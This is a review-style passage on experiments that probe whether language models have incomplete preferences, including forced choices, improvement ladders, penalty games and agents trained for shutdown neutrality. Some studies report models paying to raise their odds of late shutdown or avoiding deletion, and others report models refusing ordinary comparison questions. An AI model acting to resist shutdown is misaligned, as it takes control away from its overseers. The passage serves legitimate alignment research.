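In an early version of the study, the models refused so often that the researchers could not interpret the accuracy results. So for the main experiments, they wrote the opening of a compliant answer for the model or told it to begin with one, and repeated each question up to 100 times until they got a valid reply. They also asked the donation questions without these openings and counted how many attempts each pair took.

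All five models refused more often when a pair included entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A blanket disclaimer would be equally common for every pair, so it would not produce this pattern. The models' stated reasons poorly reflected the pattern. One model cited neutrality in 87% to 94% of its refusals, whether it ranked the entities high or low.

Refusals were especially common when both entities ranked low. For one model, the fitted equation was

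extra attempts = −7.24 × L₁ − 7.82 × L₂ + 5.97 × L₁ × L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the two entities' ratings in standard deviations above the average. If both are one standard deviation below average, the model needs about 21 more attempts than for two average entities. If only one is below average and the other is average, it needs seven or eight more.

Slama and colleagues interpret the last term as an extra reluctance to choose between two disliked entities. But the term also implies that the model needs about six fewer attempts when one entity is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below than when both are average. A model that refused more often when the options had similar ratings would show the same pattern, so some refusals may come from near ties or difficulty in ranking. The researchers sorted refusals into categories such as "personal decision", "neutrality"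 and "neither suitable", but had no category specifically for answers that called the entities equal or impossible to compare.

The rankings were much worse at predicting performance. The models answered reading questions for a user who promised to donate the prize money to one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the entity higher, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, although they had too little data to detect a small one. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested likewise put about the same effort into outcomes they ranked high and low.

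### Whether forcing a choice uncovers preferences or creates them

Some researchers force models to choose because training discourages them from stating preferences. Jee and Shaw (2026) give this reason in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. Using pairs drawn from 200 films, they asked eight models which film they preferred and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. Every model favoured critically acclaimed films over commercial hits that critics had not recognised. GPT-5.4 did so in 87.8% of these comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 77.7%. The order of the films was random, so choosing letters arbitrarily could not have produced this result.

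The donation study also supports this view. The models' refusals followed the same ranking as their answers, so the ranking affected their behaviour even when they declined to state it.

On the other view, a forced question creates a preference by making the model produce an answer that it would not otherwise give. One of the five models in the donation study gave no valid answer after 100 attempts in 37% of cases when the researchers did not supply an opening for its answer. An answer on the hundredth attempt, or after a compliant opening, may be weak evidence of what the model would do for an ordinary user. The rankings also changed when Jee and Shaw asked which film the models would recommend to a general audience, and they acknowledge that answers can shift with format and wording. GPT-4o's ranking of lives disappeared when Khan and colleagues let it answer "No preference".

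Both views can be right about the same model, depending on which two tasks it is choosing between. When one task is harmful and the other is not, forced choices agree with opt-outs, refusals and early exits, so they probably reflect a stable pattern in the model's behaviour. The evidence is weaker when both tasks are harmless, because Mythos Preview's stated preferences barely predicted its choices. When both tasks rank below doing nothing, a forced choice can show at most which one the model treats as less bad, and the model would usually do neither if it had that option.

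## Small improvements and other human tests applied to language models

How often a language model gives neutral answers or declines to choose depends partly on how its developer trained it to handle such questions. The small-improvement test avoids this problem by using only forced choices. If a model cannot rank two outcomes, slightly improving one of them should not make the model consistently choose it. The test requires improved versions of the same outcome, which the list compiled by Mazeika and colleagues mostly lacks.

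In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar supply such copies. They wanted to know whether models' values are coherent, but their results also bear on whether models' preferences are incomplete.

### Ladders of improved outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues picked outcomes from the earlier list that had some quality they could strengthen or weaken. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a ladder whose original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes." Step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, step 6 matches the happiest moment of the person's life, and step 7 exceeds it.

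GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders. To stay in the study, a ladder had to pass three tests:

- GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95% of pairs from the ladder.
- It put all seven steps in the right order when it saw them together.
- It did not find strong evidence that most of the steps changed something besides the intended quality.

One hundred ladders passed. The third test was lenient because Ajayi and colleagues kept 115 ladders with inconclusive results, in addition to the nine of 146 that passed outright. At least 91 of the final 100 therefore had inconclusive results on that test.

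Each model compared every step with 30 fixed rivals, answering only "A" or "B". It saw each pair 20 times, ten in each order. The win rates of the seven steps against one rival form a curve, so 100 ladders and 30 rivals give 3,000 curves. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls as the option improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared steps with outside rivals, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. The table shows this share for each of the 16 configurations.

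| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not tested |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not tested |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | not tested |

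Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score, so the benefit may be specific to the GPT-5.4 family. Size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs might make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

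The 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only on its initial text, is hard to compare with the other models' results. Ajayi and colleagues calculated its win rates from token probabilities instead of sampled answers. Win rates calculated this way are almost never exactly equal, so even a tiny dip between two steps makes a curve fail, whereas the other models could pass with ties.

A statistical test found an upward trend in 77.2% of the curves, and the closest curve that never changes direction explained about 93% of the variation in win rates. Many failures must therefore be local dips. Under strict monotonicity, a fall from 50% to 45%, a difference of one answer in 20, counts the same as a fall from 100% to 0%.

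### What a curve can show about incompleteness

If a model ranks the seven steps from worst to best, it cannot be indifferent between the same rival and every step. A curve that stays at 50% may therefore indicate a preferential gap. The table compares this curve with other possible ones.

| Win rates from step 1 to step 7 | Likely meaning | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | The rival ranks between steps 3 and 4 | Yes |
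| 100 at every step | Every step beats the rival | Yes |
| 50 at every step | A gap, or a weak preference hidden by position bias | Yes |
| 0, 0, 50, 50, 50, 100, 100 | The same, but over a narrower range | Yes |
| 0, 0, 100, 0, 100, 100, 100 | Contradictory preferences, or arbitrary picks inside a gap | No |

The fall in the last row fits neither a settled preference nor an even split. If the model really prefers step 3 to the rival and step 4 to step 3, it should not prefer the rival to step 4. Ajayi and colleagues count such cycles as incoherence. But in people the same cycle can be a sign of indecision, and a model that cannot rank the rival against either step could also produce it by picking arbitrarily.

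In a real example from the slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, and the win rate fell twice, from step 3 to step 4 and from step 6 to step 7. A forced choice cannot show whether the model contradicted itself or had no settled view on how ten minutes of happiness compares with an alligator's life.

### How often an undecided model would fail

Suppose a model is undecided between a rival and all seven steps, and each of its 20 answers at every step is an independent coin toss. If the seven win rates all differed, only one of their 5,040 possible orders would rise at every step. Ties raise the chance that the win rate never falls, but only to about 0.18%, so about 99.8% of these curves would fail.

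The result depends heavily on how the undecided model picks its answers:

| How an undecided model answers | Possible win rates | Curves that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each of the 20 answers | Any multiple of 5% | 99.8% |
| Tosses a coin once for each order and repeats the answer | 0%, 50% or 100% | 97% |
| Tosses a coin once for each step and picks that outcome in both orders | 0% or 100% | 94% |
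| Always gives the same letter | 50% | 0% |

Independent noise would also make most firm preferences fail the test. A model that chose the ladder option 98% of the time at every step would fail on 89% of its curves. Huynh (2026) argues more generally in *Consistency Without Alignment* that a measure of consistency needs a separately calculated random baseline.

Noise of this kind probably does not explain most failures in the ladder study, because Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0. At that setting a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the ten repetitions in each order are nearly identical. They also observe that models were decisive in single comparisons, with win rates near 0 or 1 instead of one half. This counts against the first two rows of the table but not the third, because some quirk of the wording in each comparison could lead an undecided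 model to choose the same option in both orders and so look decisive.

The temperature setting may not have worked as intended. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) left out the GPT-5 family because those models did not support a temperature of 0. If some GPT-5.4 configurations did not support it either, their answers varied more than the design assumes. Where the setting did work, the trend test overstates the evidence because it treats 20 nearly identical answers as independent.

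Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise does not explain their results, because it would affect every topic equally. Without reasoning, 68% of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, compared with 38% for personal freedom. But noise changes more choices when two options are close in value. If saving a life is preferred to most alternatives at every step, those curves will stay near 100% and pass. The comparison also uses only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

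Rewording each step several times would help. If the falls appear at different steps under different wordings, the model is probably picking arbitrarily among options it cannot rank or finds hard to compare. Falls that stay at the same steps across wordings would be better evidence of contradictory preferences.

### The flat curves of Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, yet its average win rate barely rose from step 1 to step 7. It could tell the steps apart, choosing the better one about 98% of the time within ladders. Flat curves with correctly ordered steps are a positive result on the small-improvement test, provided the curves are flat near 50%.

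Most of Opus's curves seem to be flat near 0% or 100% instead. Ajayi and colleagues used the step and the rival to predict answers they had held back. Their accuracy measure was the chance that the prediction was higher for a comparison the ladder option won than for one it lost, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 94% for Opus without reasoning and 96% with it. When they shuffled the step numbers, it was still about 76%, higher than for any other model. Knowing the rival therefore helps a lot in predicting Opus's choice, but it wouldn't help at all if the curves were at 50% for every rival. For many pairs, the rival is probably so much better or worse than the ladder option that seven steps of improvement make no difference.

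Flat curves also inflate the score, because a curve passes if it never falls. A model whose choices depended only on the rivals, not on the ladders, would score 100%. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus's curves never fell but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one.

A minority of cases could still be preferential gaps that don't show up in these averages. Researchers could find candidates by listing the curves that stay at 50% for several steps, then test them by improving the other option too, as in Hare's two-sided test. If the model splits its answers whichever option is improved, even after a correction for position bias, a weak preference is no longer a good explanation.

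### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied one option in steps, but by making it worse. The study prompted eight models to maximise their points in a game where they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a cut in computing capacity, restrictions on what the model could do, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. A sixth version of the game instead offered free time for choosing 2. The penalty or reward ranged from 0 to 10 in intensity, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

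Of the 48 combinations of model and category, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship between intensity and choice. Mikaelson and colleagues then sorted the combinations by the size and smoothness of the change:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Large, gradual change | 1 |
| Clear change, usually at a threshold | 4 |
| Significant but small or irregular change | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

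They count only the first five, or 10.4%, as meaningfully coherent. This is probably too strict because, as with the ladders, a small dip caused by noise can disqualify a clear trend. The rate at which GPT-4o chose the top score varied by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions grew, but the change was not steady enough to count.

A "no trade-off" result does not mean that a model has no preferences. Claude Opus 4.1's choices did not change at all in four categories, but it gave up the top score as soon as deletion became possible. A model that always takes the most points, whatever the restriction, has a perfectly consistent ranking, though it may just be following the instruction to maximise points.

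None of the 48 results shows a preferential gap, because a gradual change could come from a gap or from noise around a single threshold. Researchers could easily adapt the game to test for a gap. They could find the penalty intensity at which a model takes the top score half the time, then add a sweetener by raising that score from 3 points to 3.1. If the model still splits its choices, even though it picks 3.1 points over 3 when there is no penalty, it may be unable to rank the two options.

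### Charging a model to defer

Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model will pay to put off a choice. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) let models answer "uncertain" when the sources in a prompt contradicted each other, but it didn't charge them for that answer.

A paid test works only if the payment affects the model's choices. Promised outcomes are a poor form of payment, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models made no more effort for outcomes they ranked highly. Points worked for some models in *Beyond Mimicry*, and a user's money might also work. Reusens and colleagues had models choose between hotel rooms for a user, and inferred from 240 choices how much extra a model would pay for features such as a harbour view. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro made reasonably consistent trade-offs with price. Several smaller models often picked the first room whatever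 its features, or appeared to prefer higher prices, so a fee would not work for them.

Another possible penalty is a delay for the user. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models consistently accepted modest sums in return for inconveniences such as waiting, while Claude and GPT-4o accepted only considerably larger ones. Researchers would therefore have to set the length of the delay separately for each model.

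The experiment could work as follows:

1. Offer the same task with and without a fee, in both orders. Continue only with models that nearly always avoid the fee.
2. Let the model reason for as long as it likes about tasks A and B, so that it does not need to defer to get more time to think.
3. Offer A, B or "decide later" for a small fee. If the model defers, show it the same two tasks later in the conversation and require a choice.
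4. Include pairs of identical tasks and pairs in which one task is plainly better. Deferral there would measure habit or confusion, like the single-headset menus in the study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues.
5. Sweeten A, then B, and check whether the model still pays to wait.

A model that pays to avoid choosing only when it cannot settle between two options, and still pays when either option is slightly improved, would give better evidence of a gap in its preferences than one that answers "it depends" for free. As with people, a refusal to pay would not rule out a gap.

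### Selling a random choice

A model's output is random at most temperature settings, but the model can't necessarily randomize a choice deliberately. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters, with a stated probability for each. When the models reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, four of them always chose the letter with the higher probability, and the other two almost always did. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

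Other work supports the need for a real randomizing device. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, models still showed strong preferences when the prompt told them to answer randomly. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), stronger models followed random numbers from the system when the prompt hinted that they should.

Models' answers would be hard to interpret if they were asked the same question several times in a row, as Agranov and Ortoleva did with students. When Foster asked for an even mix and showed models their earlier choices, five of the six switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so it appears to have balanced the totals rather than chosen at random.

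Foster also gave models the random-number tool in a game where one player tries to match the other's action and the other tries to avoid a match. With symmetric payoffs, which give no reason to favour either action, Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions. This fell to 7% when one player's prize for a particular match was larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the tool in every decision with symmetric payoffs and in 38% with the largest prize. Some models therefore seem to use free randomness mainly when they are indifferent, although being unpredictable is also a useful strategy in this game.

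Free coin tosses in moral choices are not much more informative. Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely tossed a coin to decide who gets a kidney. After training on 3,960 human decisions, models chose the coin much more often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Training can evidently get a model to express indecision without teaching it to recognize when people are undecided.

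No study seems to have measured how much a language model values letting a coin flip decide between two options. The closest may be *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), in which models chose between a lottery over two equally valuable currencies and a sure amount worth 100%, 80% or 50% as much. They strongly favoured the sure amount when it was in the currency that people in the prompt had chosen, though less so as its value fell. Prompts for a randomization test should therefore not mention what people chose.

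In a priced version of the test, a model could choose A, choose B, or pay a fee for a random draw between them. The software should carry out the option drawn, because in Foster's experiments the model could ignore the number drawn. An indifferent model might accept a free draw but should refuse to pay for one, and no model should pay for a draw between identical options. A model that paid for a draw between different options would not be merely indifferent, but it might have a complete preference for hedging or think a random draw fairer.

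### Giving a model something to keep

A model can own something only in the sense that its prompt says it does. Experimenters can therefore easily assign it each option in turn, because a new conversation carries no memory of the last one.

Existing studies of defaults had other aims. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), models chose between baskets of prizes and could accept or decline a default. The default was the basket that would be worth the most if all prizes had equal value, so accepting it could be a sensible shortcut. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) used token probabilities to measure how far a pre-filled choice shifts a model's answers. The effect depended on the wording and presentation, so the researchers conclude that susceptibility to defaults is not a stable property of a model.

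Another way to test for inertia is to compare buying and selling prices, since inertia makes people ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models instead asked less to sell than they would pay to buy. This is evidence against a general tendency to keep what the prompt has given them, but not against incomplete preferences, which need not cause inertia.

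No study appears to have made each option the default in turn and offered a small bonus for switching. Such an experiment could tell a model that a random draw had assigned it task A, then offer task B plus a bonus. In another conversation, the model would start with B and be offered A plus a bonus. Refusing both swaps would fit Bewley's inertia rule, unless the model also refused a slightly improved version of the task it already had. That refusal would suggest habit or an effect of the word "keep" in the prompt.

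### Reasoning length in place of response time

A model's reply time depends on hardware and server load, so researchers instead count the tokens it writes while reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares this count with human response times in dilemmas about content moderation. It also describes earlier work in which the two measures correlated at 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task. Longer questions take people longer to read and may lead models to write more. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length correlated with human response time at 0.67, so the researchers removed its effect from both response times and token counts before comparing them.

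These studies concern difficulty, not incompleteness. Long reasoning could come from a near tie, a gap in the ranking or a complicated calculation. The ladders can help distinguish a near tie from the other two. If a model has a complete ranking and can easily compare the options, its reasoning should be longest at the step closest in value to the rival option and shorter on either side. If the ranking has a gap, the reasoning might stay long over several steps.

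A hard calculation could produce the same plateau, so researchers should repeat the test with options whose values the prompt determines, like the goods in Shubatt and Yang's experiments. If the plateau is just as wide with those options, the difficulty of the calculation can explain it on its own.

For models that answer without reasoning, researchers can measure hesitation by how evenly a model splits probability between the two outcomes. They can get this split from token probabilities or estimate it by sampling repeatedly at a temperature above 0, but they must correct for position bias either way. Sampling at temperature 0, as in the ladder study, hides most of the variation this measure relies on.

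## Agents designed to have incomplete preferences

When researchers test a person or an ordinary language model, they don't know in advance whether there is a preferential gap. A few researchers have instead trained AI agents to have gaps in a specific place, so they can compare their measurements with a known target.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley introduced the idea of giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences has a reason to prevent shutdown if it would rather keep running, and a reason to cause it if it would rather stop. Making the agent indifferent helps little, because a slight improvement to either option would make the agent prefer that option. Thornley therefore proposes that agents have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything an agent does until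 shutdown.

Suppose an agent has to summarise a legal case. If it shuts down after 60,000 steps, it can deliver a summary that scores 3 or one that scores 1. If it shuts down after 100,000 steps, the possible scores are 6 and 4. The agent should prefer 3 to 1 and 6 to 4, but have no preference between either short run and either long run. These preferences are incomplete, because if the agent were indifferent between the short run scoring 3 and both long runs, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two long runs, but it prefers the one that scores 6.

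In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses each. By this definition, an agent that chooses X 70% of the time has no preference, whereas in a random utility model the same 70% would count as a noisy preference for X.

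### A reward for varying the length

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to move around small grids and collect coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4.

The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, without any memory of its earlier attempts. In attempt i, a coin worth c earns

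λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at the start. The table sets λ to 0.9 and assumes that the agent always collects the best coin for the length it chooses.

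| Attempt | Earlier choices | Reward for a long run | Reward for a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Long | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | Long, long | 0.900 | 1.111 |
| 3 | Long, short | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An agent that always chooses the long run earns 2.849 over three attempts, while one that picks a length at random each time earns 3.004 on average. Alternating between lengths would earn 3.054, but the agent can't do this because it can't remember its last choice. If it presses the button and then takes only the coin worth 2, it loses half the reward for that attempt. Thornley and colleagues prove that the agent maximizes its expected reward only by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

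### Neutrality and Usefulness

Two scores measure how close an agent comes to this target. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.88, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects,

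Σ P(l) × E(C given l) / (highest possible E(C given l)),

where C is the value of the coins collected.

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents on one grid at a time. Cullen and colleagues then used two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, and tested them on 200 others. In both studies, some agents received a standard reward equal to the coin's value.

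| Agents | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | Standard | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Simple agents, one grid | Discounted for repetition | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new grids | Standard | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new grids | Discounted for repetition | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | Standard | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new grids | Discounted for repetition | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The discounted reward led agents to choose lengths at random even on unfamiliar grids. Surprisingly, it also raised Usefulness there. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. But an average Neutrality of 0.75 is hard to interpret, because the agents could have split their choices about 79–21 on every grid, or split them evenly on three-quarters of the grids and always chosen the same length on the rest.

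### Language models that choose when to shut down

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 0.97 on Neutrality. In October 2026 they updated *Towards shutdownable agents* after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. They repeated the work with four larger open models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. Like the legal summary, the prompts offered a choice of shutdown time and quality of work.

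After training, Neutrality ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained on the standard reward. Usefulness was at least 0.99. A model that chose evenly would score only about 0.90 on Neutrality, because the researchers calculated it from eight answers per prompt. Option order explains little of the trained models' Neutrality, because they varied their answers almost as much when the order stayed the same.

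A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they shut down. In one prompt, the agent has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with a summary scoring 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with a summary scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the score to 1 for early shutdown and 7 for late shutdown. The expected score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5.

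An agent with the intended preferences should decline. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves this from the lack of preference between lengths and some further conditions, one of which is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make either more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that breaks this condition to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

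The table shows how often models paid to influence shutdown. In the small-gain version, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, standard reward | Main test, discounted reward | Small gain, standard reward | Small gain, discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
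| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Training on the discounted reward made all four models less likely to pay to change the odds of shutdown, although no training prompt had involved such payments. All four still paid most of the time on the main test.

### A preferential gap or a trained habit

The two tests give conflicting results for the same models. Judged by Neutrality, gpt-oss-20b has almost no preference between run lengths, but in three-quarters of its answers it gives something up for a better chance of a long run. It may have learned to pick at random when a prompt offers a direct choice of shutdown time, but still maximise the expected score when a prompt gives probabilities. An even split is therefore weak evidence of a preferential gap, even in a model whose developers tried to create one.

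However, more randomness in every answer cannot fully explain the change. When influencing shutdown improved the work at one shutdown time and made it no worse at the other, the trained models did so in 95% to 100% of their answers. When it lowered both the expected score and the quality at each time, they did so in only 3% to 8%. Randomness would also push choices towards 50%, but Qwen and Granite fell below 50% on the small-gain test. Still, an agent with the intended gap should refuse to give up quality to influence shutdown, however large the gain in expected score. These models made that trade more often when the gain was larger, which suggests that expected score still affected their choices but carried less weight.

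The small-improvement test would be a more direct check. An experimenter could take a trained agent and raise the reward for one run length, without further training. The agent should always choose the improved run over the original run of the same length, but should not choose that length more often than before. Neutrality alone could miss a failure. If the agent chose the long run 30% of the time before its reward was raised and 70% afterward, its neutrality score would be 0.88 both times.

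Thornley and colleagues ran a related experiment in which one run length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth x. They did not divide the reward by m, so the two lengths were unequally rewarding. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every x from 0.1 to 10, so the training method tolerates unequal rewards, but an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still scores about 0.5. A coin worth 10 also remains the better choice until the agent has chosen it 22 more times than the other coin, since 10 × 0.9²² is just under 1. Because the researchers trained new agents for each x, the experiment did not test how an existing agent responds to a sweetener.

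Dividing by m directly trains agents to ignore how the rewards available at different lengths compare. An agent that ignored a sweetener on a new task would therefore have a gap in the behavioural sense, but it might not have weighed the two runs and found them impossible to rank.

### What the gaps cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that agents of this kind sacrifice too much performance. Longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, but Usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it half the time averages 3. Both have a perfect Usefulness score of 1. If the larger coin were worth 100, they would average 100 and 51, and both would still score 1.

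Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off keeping the money whether or not he is jailed. The tax dodger ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent ignores its power to extend its run.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't use "Usefulness" in its ordinary sense. They avoid scoring agents by the total value of their coins because the highest score would then go to agents that always prefer the longer run. Thornley replies more broadly that agents in the real world rarely choose a run length outright. They are uncertain when they will be shut down, and can work well by taking the probabilities of shutdown at different times as given. In the legal example, the agent would decline to write the script but still produce the best summary it could, losing 0.4 points out of 5.5.

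This reply limits the loss but doesn't remove it, because it takes the probabilities as given, which is what Thorstad objects to. The higher Usefulness on new grids doesn't address his objection either, because it comes from the measure he criticises.

He also doubts that the problem requires incomplete preferences. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting until told to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. An agent could prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, either because it cares about the request or because it takes the request as a warning that continuing would do harm. Cullen and colleagues intend their method as a backup in case training fails to make an agent care about what people want. They expect neutrality about run length to be easier to train because run length is simple and easy to observe, but they have not yet tested this.

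### Whether optimizing agents can recognise a hard choice

Thornley's agents have preference gaps only where their designers put them. Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise fixed objectives cannot recognise for themselves that two options are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in his terms.

Many agents with several objectives combine them into a single score. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, may add up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress, and choose the path with the best total. For any two paths, either one has a better total or the totals are equal, so the agent has complete preferences by design.

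Other systems keep the objectives separate and list every option that no alternative beats on all of them. This list doesn't identify hard choices either. It would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because each does better on some objective, although nobody finds that choice hard. It would also include options that are exactly equal in overall value. Entropy and the Neutrality score can't identify hard choices either, because an even spread of choices can have several causes.

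Wang's solution is to give an agent several scoring rules with slightly different weights and let it form a preference only when all of them agree. If they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. The job seeker with two weightings of salary and leisure is an example of such an agent.

Wang offers this only as a concept, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Someone would have to decide which weightings to include, and including a wider range would make more choices count as hard. Wang intends the different weightings to represent equally acceptable priorities, but scoring rules learned from data might also disagree because some of them are wrong. The agent would flag a hard choice in either case.

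Wang's argument is strongest for agents that calculate a fixed score each time they choose. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to maximise a single numerical reward, yet the agents learned to choose at random between runs of different lengths, so optimisation during training doesn't guarantee that the finished agent will rank every pair of options. Wang accepts that his argument may not apply directly to language models, which can describe a choice as hard, but he regards a model that does so as playing the role of a decision-maker.

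An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to decide what to do. It could ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it had a preference. Wang thinks that no current AI can revise its objectives as people do, and that letting an agent rewrite its own could be dangerous. Asking a person is often too slow, for example when a self-driving car has to choose a path in traffic.
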